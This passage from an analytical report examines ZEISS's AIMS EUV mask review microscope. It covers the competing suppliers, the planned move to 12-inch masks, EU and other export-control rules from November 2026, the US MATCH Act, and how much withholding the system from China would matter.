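| AIRES | Zone plates | Not disclosed | Claimed | No customer named |
| SREM | Scanned spot | Not disclosed | No public claim | Revenue by early 2023, according to ESOL's CEO |
| FREM | Full-field, according to Kang | Not disclosed | Claimed | One reported sale, unconfirmed |
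| Samsung's microscope (2017) | Zone plate, scanned spot | Laser and gas | No, built for 0.33 NA | Samsung's own masks |

### What "only supplier" can mean

AIMS EUV is probably not the only EUV review microscope ever sold, because ESOL has earned revenue from SREM. This evidence doesn't depend on the reported sale in Japan. The revenue could have come from measuring customers' masks rather than from selling machines, but the later account of deliveries to mask companies makes sales more likely.

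The claim that AIMS EUV is the only such microscope proven in volume production is much better supported. ZEISS describes version 3.0 as "production proven" and reports systems at several chipmakers, whereas neither EUV Tech nor ESOL has named a factory that depends on its microscope. Published comparisons with printed wafers also support AIMS EUV. But the evidence of production use comes from ZEISS itself, and chipmakers seldom discuss their mask shops, so a rival could be in regular use without any public sign of it.

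*EUV mask technologies*, an industry study from November 2024, names two successful suppliers each for mask blanks, multi-beam mask writers and EUV mask inspection, but only Zeiss for defect review. The study concentrates on leading companies, so a small newcomer such as ESOL could have sold a few systems without appearing in it. It also notes that "AIMS" has become a general term for microscopes that review mask defects, so a document that mentions an AIMS tool may not mean Zeiss's product.

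Other EUV microscopes can, in principle, do the same job as the AIMS EUV. Samsung judged repairs with its own EUV microscope in 2017, and Lu and colleagues later matched images from another EUV review microscope to wafer prints. Outsiders cannot tell whether a rival can do the work fast and repeatably enough for a busy mask shop, with the illumination settings the shop needs. A buyer could find out by having each supplier measure the same defects and comparing the results with a printed wafer.

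### Why Lasertec is not a direct rival

Lasertec also sells machines that examine EUV masks with 13.5 nm light, but its ACTIS systems search patterned masks for defects rather than review defects already found. Asia Electronics Industry's *Lasertec Unveils New EUV Mask Inspection System* (2025) dates the first ACTIS system to 2019 and describes a new model, the A200HiT, that inspects masks three times as fast. Chip factories can use the new model to check masks when they arrive and at intervals afterwards.

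ACTIS produces the list of sites that AIMS EUV then reviews. A more sensitive inspection system may find more suspected defects, which would give AIMS EUV more sites to review. The two systems can also compete to a limited extent, because a mask shop that trusted its inspection results enough might send fewer sites to review. But a machine built to search whole masks quickly will not necessarily reproduce the scanner's image well.

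Lasertec also sells the ABICS E320, an inspection and review system for EUV mask blanks (Lasertec, 2024). It searches the blank at 40 times magnification and then looks more closely at 1,500 times, according to Lasertec's *EUV Mask Blanks Inspection and Review System*. The closer view helps to classify a buried defect and locate it precisely. But a blank has no chip pattern yet, so the machine cannot measure how much a defect would change a printed line. Lasertec has the EUV expertise to enter Zeiss's market, but neither ACTIS nor the ABICS E320 is evidence that it has done so.

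### Scanner optics are a separate bottleneck

Zeiss's position in scanner optics is easy to confuse with its position in mask review. *삼성·SK하이닉스 대형 팹 투자에 대응 준비 마쳤다* (장, 2026), an interview with the head of ZEISS Korea, describes Zeiss as the exclusive supplier of high-performance optics to ASML, the only maker of EUV scanners. A shortage of these optics would limit how many scanners ASML could build. The article also reports that in July 2026 ZEISS announced plans to add 25,000 m² to its semiconductor plant in Oberkochen, partly for High-NA optics.

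None of this is evidence of a shortage of AIMS EUV. The microscope draws on some of the same mirror-making expertise as EUV scanners, so the two could compete for specialists or equipment, but there is no public evidence that they do. Chipmakers also need far fewer review microscopes than scanners. Showing a shortage would require delivery times or order backlog for AIMS EUV itself, and ZEISS publishes neither.

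### Larger masks could reopen the market

A planned move to larger masks could give Zeiss's rivals a new opportunity. High-NA scanners shrink the pattern eightfold along the scan, so a standard 6-inch mask covers only half the usual area on the wafer. The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks* explains that the scanners therefore cannot print the largest AI chips in a single exposure. According to ASML, Intel's current solutions are to arrange the chip's layout to fit the smaller area or to stitch two exposures together.

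In September 2026 ASML and TSMC launched an initiative to move the industry to 12-inch masks. They plan to have a pilot line by 2031 and to use the larger masks in production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). Intel and Samsung also support the change, but Chen notes that only TSMC gave a schedule. TSMC plans to start qualifying production lines and suppliers' equipment by 2031, according to *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target* by DIGITIMES analyst Huang (2026).

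A review microscope for the new format would need a different load port, handling system and stage, and probably a larger vacuum chamber. The imaging optics might need less change because they view only about 10 µm of the mask at a time. In its announcement with Samsung, ASML (2026) mentions the need for new mask technologies and "supporting infrastructure" but doesn't name review systems or their suppliers.

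If the industry moved away from 6-inch masks, every supplier would have to adapt its equipment, and mask makers would have to buy new systems or upgrades. EUV Tech and ESOL could then compete for those orders without persuading customers to replace a microscope that already works. Zeiss would still start with tested optics and existing customers. The first customer system came about seven years after the 2010 agreement, and the 2031 pilot line is less than five years away, so a newcomer without a working microscope would have little time. High-NA production will begin with 6-inch masks, so mask makers will still need the present systems into the 2030s.

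## What export controls cover and what denying the system would achieve

Until 20 November 2026, the EU's export control list had no entry for equipment that reviews EUV masks. From that date, a German exporter should assume that AIMS EUV needs a licence unless the wording of a new entry or an official classification shows otherwise.

### The EU list before and after November 2026

The EU's dual-use list covers civilian goods that also have military uses. Section 3B deals with equipment for making and testing chips. The version that the EU (2025) published on 14 November 2025 applied for about a year and had separate entries for most of the things AIMS EUV works with:

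- 3B001.f: scanners with a light source below 193 nm, which includes every EUV scanner
- 3B001.j: mask blanks with a molybdenum and silicon mirror, made for EUV lithography
- 3B001.g and 3B501.l: finished masks, including EUV masks
- 3B501.m: EUV pellicles

None of these covers a microscope that examines masks, and neither does any broader entry in 3B. The headings of 3B001 and 3B501 refer to equipment for manufacturing semiconductor devices, but the words "as follows" limit them to the items listed underneath. 3B002 covers equipment for testing semiconductor devices, and 3B503 covers electron microscopes that image chips. An official would have a weak case for calling AIMS EUV an accessory "specially designed" for a scanner, because the microscope works without a scanner.

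The software entry 3D003 covers programs specially designed to develop patterns on EUV masks by modelling how they will print. Digital FlexIllu, Zeiss's software for emulating illumination settings, also calculates images, but to judge a finished mask. It probably fell outside the entry, though a version sold for optimising mask patterns might be covered.

The Commission adopted the next update on 14 September 2026. The new items include equipment for "developing and inspecting" EUV masks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Bollhalder's *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* (2026) also lists EUV mask inspection among the additions. AEB, which makes export-control software, places the mask equipment under 3B501 in its guide *Check your material master* and identifies the law as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, in force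 since 20 November.

These are summaries, and whether AIMS EUV is covered depends on the wording of the entry itself. If the entry covers any equipment designed to inspect EUV masks, it very probably includes review systems. The industry uses "inspection" loosely. For example, the study in which Zeiss and imec tested AIMS EUV against printed wafers has "Mask Defect Inspection" in its title. If the entry instead covers only machines that search a whole mask or meet a minimum scanning speed, AIMS EUV could fall outside it. An exporter who is unsure can ask BAFA, the German export licensing office, for an opinion on the classification.

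If the entry does include review, the effect on Zeiss's existing customers depends on where they are. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* explains that a general authorisation called EU001 lets companies export most listed items to the US, the UK, Japan and several other countries without applying for a licence each time. It does not cover Taiwan or South Korea. Zeiss could probably export a system to Intel in the US under EU001, but would need a specific licence to export one to TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in Korea. The exporter would still need to check that the new mask entry is not one of the exceptions to EU001.

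### National lists and end-use rules

Germany has a national control list for goods that the EU list does not cover. On 23 July 2024 it added items including quantum computers, parametric signal amplifiers and cryogenic cooling units, according to the law firm Noerr's *Germany expands export controls on emerging technologies* (2024). Noerr's examples do not include EUV mask review, but they are not the full list. Germany amended the underlying ordinance again on 29 October 2025, as Bundesgesetzblatt's *Zweiundzwanzigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (2025) records, so the 2024 text is no longer enough to classify the system. The national list now matters mainly if the new EU entry turns out not to cover mask review.

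Other countries' lists can also affect whether AIMS EUV needs a licence. The Netherlands extended its controls to measuring and inspection equipment, in part so that ASML would apply for licences there rather than in the US (Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*). The Dutch list does not bind a German exporter directly, but Article 10 of the EU regulation lets one member state require a licence for goods on another's national list, and the Commission publishes a compilation of these lists for that purpose (Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026)). Germany could therefore have required a licence for AIMS EUV before November 2026 if an entry in the compilation covered it.

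An unlisted machine may still need a licence because of its intended use. Article 4 of the regulation applies to goods meant for weapons of mass destruction, and to military uses in countries under an arms embargo. Exporters usually need a licence if the authorities have informed them of such a use or they already know of it. In Flanders and Wallonia, grounds for suspicion are enough, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). These rules could stop a shipment to a chip factory that supplies the military, but they are poorly suited to keeping mask equipment from an entire country, because the authorities must link each shipment to a particular use.

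### The rules outside the EU

Japan matters because Lasertec makes its EUV inspection machines there. In July 2023 Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls, including equipment for inspecting EUV masks. This wording clearly covers Lasertec's machines, but as in the EU, it is unclear whether it covers a review microscope.

US export law can apply to a machine built in Germany if it contains more than a set share of controlled US parts, or if it counts as the direct product of certain US technology or software under the foreign direct product rule. Whether either condition is met depends on the parts and design tools Zeiss uses, the destination and the buyer. Outsiders cannot determine this without Zeiss's records. EUV Tech builds its rival microscope in California, so US export law applies to it directly.

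| Jurisdiction | Entry or rule | Is EUV mask review covered? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, previous list | 3B001, 3B501 | No | 15 November 2025 to 19 November 2026 |
| EU, current list | 3B501, equipment for EUV masks | Probably, depending on the wording | From 20 November 2026 |
| Germany | National list, Part I, Section B | Unconfirmed | Expanded July 2024, ordinance amended October 2025 |
| Netherlands | National controls on measuring and inspection equipment | Possibly | Check the rules in force on the shipping date |
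| Japan | EUV mask inspection equipment | Depends on whether "inspection" includes review | July 2023 |
| US | 3B entries and foreign direct product rules | Unconfirmed | Check the rules in force on the shipping date |
| South Korea | National list of strategic items | Unconfirmed | Check the rules in force on the shipping date |

An unconfirmed row does not mean that the system can be shipped without a licence. The Korean row also affects policy, because ESOL sells EUV review microscopes from South Korea. If South Korea did not control their export, a buyer that Germany turned away could try ESOL.

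### The MATCH Act

A bill in the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would extend US controls on chipmaking equipment to European companies, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The bill's aim suggests that current US rules leave European manufacturers some freedom.

The MATCH Act had not become law by 5 December 2026, but it may be close. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The article's subject tags include the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export bills to the defence bill, and his was the last approval needed (Faisal,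 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The MATCH Act is probably one of the three, but only the text of the defence bill can confirm this and show what remains of the original proposal.

European governments object mainly to the US imposing controls without their agreement. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France and three other countries supported the Dutch position, and the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Xinhua and People's Daily are Chinese state media with an interest in showing the allies divided, but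 *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (The Star, 2026) also reports the EU's support for the Netherlands.

Zeiss warned that the US measures would burden European high-tech companies disproportionately and could disrupt supply chains. The warning does not show whether the bill covers AIMS EUV, because Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's scanners and would suffer from lower ASML sales either way.

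### A country without an EUV scanner

A chip factory needs AIMS EUV only if it can use EUV masks, which requires an EUV scanner. Denying the system to a factory without an EUV scanner does not reduce its chip output.

Many of the most advanced chips depend on EUV masks. TSMC uses EUV for some layers of Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell AI processors, and the newest memory chips also have EUV layers. But the Chinese company SMIC has made less advanced chips, of the 7 nm class, without EUV by exposing the same layer several times with 193 nm light. Mask shops review the 193 nm masks for those chips with older equipment. To hinder this production through mask review, a government would have to restrict 193 nm microscopes, but the descriptions of the new EU entry mention only EUV.

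One reason to keep AIMS EUV from a country that has no scanner is still that engineers there could take the microscope apart and learn something about building a scanner from its light source, vacuum stage and mirrors. The benefit would be limited, because they could measure a finished mirror's shape and coating but would not learn how to polish one to the same accuracy. A scanner also needs much larger mirrors and a far stronger light source.

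### A country that builds its own scanner

This case may soon apply to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV scanner earlier that year. The machine generated EUV light but had not produced working chips, and the team was still struggling to match Western precision optics. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

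A team with a working scanner would need good masks before mass production, because it could not test the scanner without them. A review microscope would be especially useful at this stage. When a line prints badly in the same place in every exposure, the cause may be the mask or an error in the scanner's optics, and an image from a separate, trusted microscope would help the team determine which. A mature chip factory needs this less because it already knows how its scanner behaves.

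The team could manage without AIMS EUV, but it would lose time and use more scanner hours. The simplest substitute is a print check, which takes almost three days. One test wafer shows all of a mask's defects, so their number hardly matters. A chip with twelve EUV masks would need 36 test prints if each mask needs one print to judge its defects and two more to check repairs, but the factory can work on several masks at once. A delay of a week or two is a nuisance for a processor that will be in production for years. The scanner time could be a bigger problem, since a prototype scanner is likely to break down often and its developers need it for other tests.

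A microscope at a synchrotron could review masks without using the scanner. The Berkeley microscope of 2010 took about 45 seconds per image, so seven focus settings at each of 100 sites would need just under nine hours of exposure. AIMS EUV would take two to four hours at its specified rates. China has several synchrotrons and could build a similar microscope at one of them. Such a microscope could serve a development programme with a few dozen masks a year. A busy mask shop would find it harder to share beam time and to carry masks to another site without contaminating them.

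The third possibility is a home-made microscope like Samsung's, which uses a zone plate instead of the precision mirrors that make AIMS EUV so hard to copy. But Samsung could check its results against wafers from a proven ASML scanner, which a Chinese team would initially be unable to do.

Poorer review would also reduce yield, the share of chips that work, especially for large chips. A scanner with standard 6-inch masks and fourfold reduction exposes an area of up to 26 mm by 33 mm at a time. Eight phone processors of about 100 mm² fit in that area, so a missed defect that ruins one of them reduces output by an eighth. A large AI processor can fill almost the whole area, so the same defect could ruin every chip. The factory would soon notice this and replace or repair the mask, so the lasting loss would be wafers and time.

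### Spare parts and service

A supplier can also withhold service from systems it has already delivered. For AIMS EUV, this would currently affect mainly friendly countries, because ZEISS describes its customers as the leading chipmakers and there is no public evidence of a system in China. Withholding service would become useful only if a system reached China through resale or a customer moved one there.

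The law treats parts, technology and software differently. Entry 3B501 extends to specially designed components, so if it now includes review microscopes, a replacement mirror made for AIMS EUV needs a licence too. An ordinary vacuum pump or camera needs its own classification. Under the 2025 list, entry 3E001 covered technology for developing or producing equipment in 3B, but not for using it, so repair instructions could fall outside the list even when the microscope was on it. The list controlled software for using the equipment only for certain 3B entries, so an exporter must check whether the 2026 update added mask equipment to those entries.

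Nobody outside Zeiss can say how long a system would run without the company's support. Its light source and optics need upkeep, and if a user could not replace them, the system would become slower or less accurate before it stopped working. An owner who expected to lose support could also buy spare parts in advance.

### Is a second layer worth having?

Supporters of controls on mask equipment can argue that the ban on scanner exports may not keep China from getting EUV scanners forever. If China builds its own, a control on AIMS EUV will already be in place and will add delay at a different step. Zeiss also loses few sales to China under the control, because a country without EUV scanners has almost no reason to buy the system.

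Critics can argue that the control is unnecessary while the scanner ban works and easy to evade if the ban fails. They can also object that requiring licences for Taiwan and South Korea burdens Zeiss's actual customers. Šefčovič said at the November meeting that European export controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". If he is right, there is little need for further US pressure, but he was speaking about European controls in general and defending them in a dispute.

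Another objection is that export controls encourage the target country to develop its own equipment. This is a serious concern when Chinese factories already buy a foreign machine in large numbers, because a ban leaves that market to local manufacturers. The objection is weaker for AIMS EUV, which has no sizable Chinese market. The ban on EUV scanners also already gives China a strong reason to develop the whole EUV process, including mask review.

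The control therefore makes most sense as a precaution with few drawbacks, provided that Germany quickly issues licences for Taiwan and South Korea. It would be more valuable if China had a working scanner but no good EUV microscope. It would be much less valuable if a Chinese laboratory showed that its own microscope could reliably predict printed defects, or if ESOL could sell freely in China.
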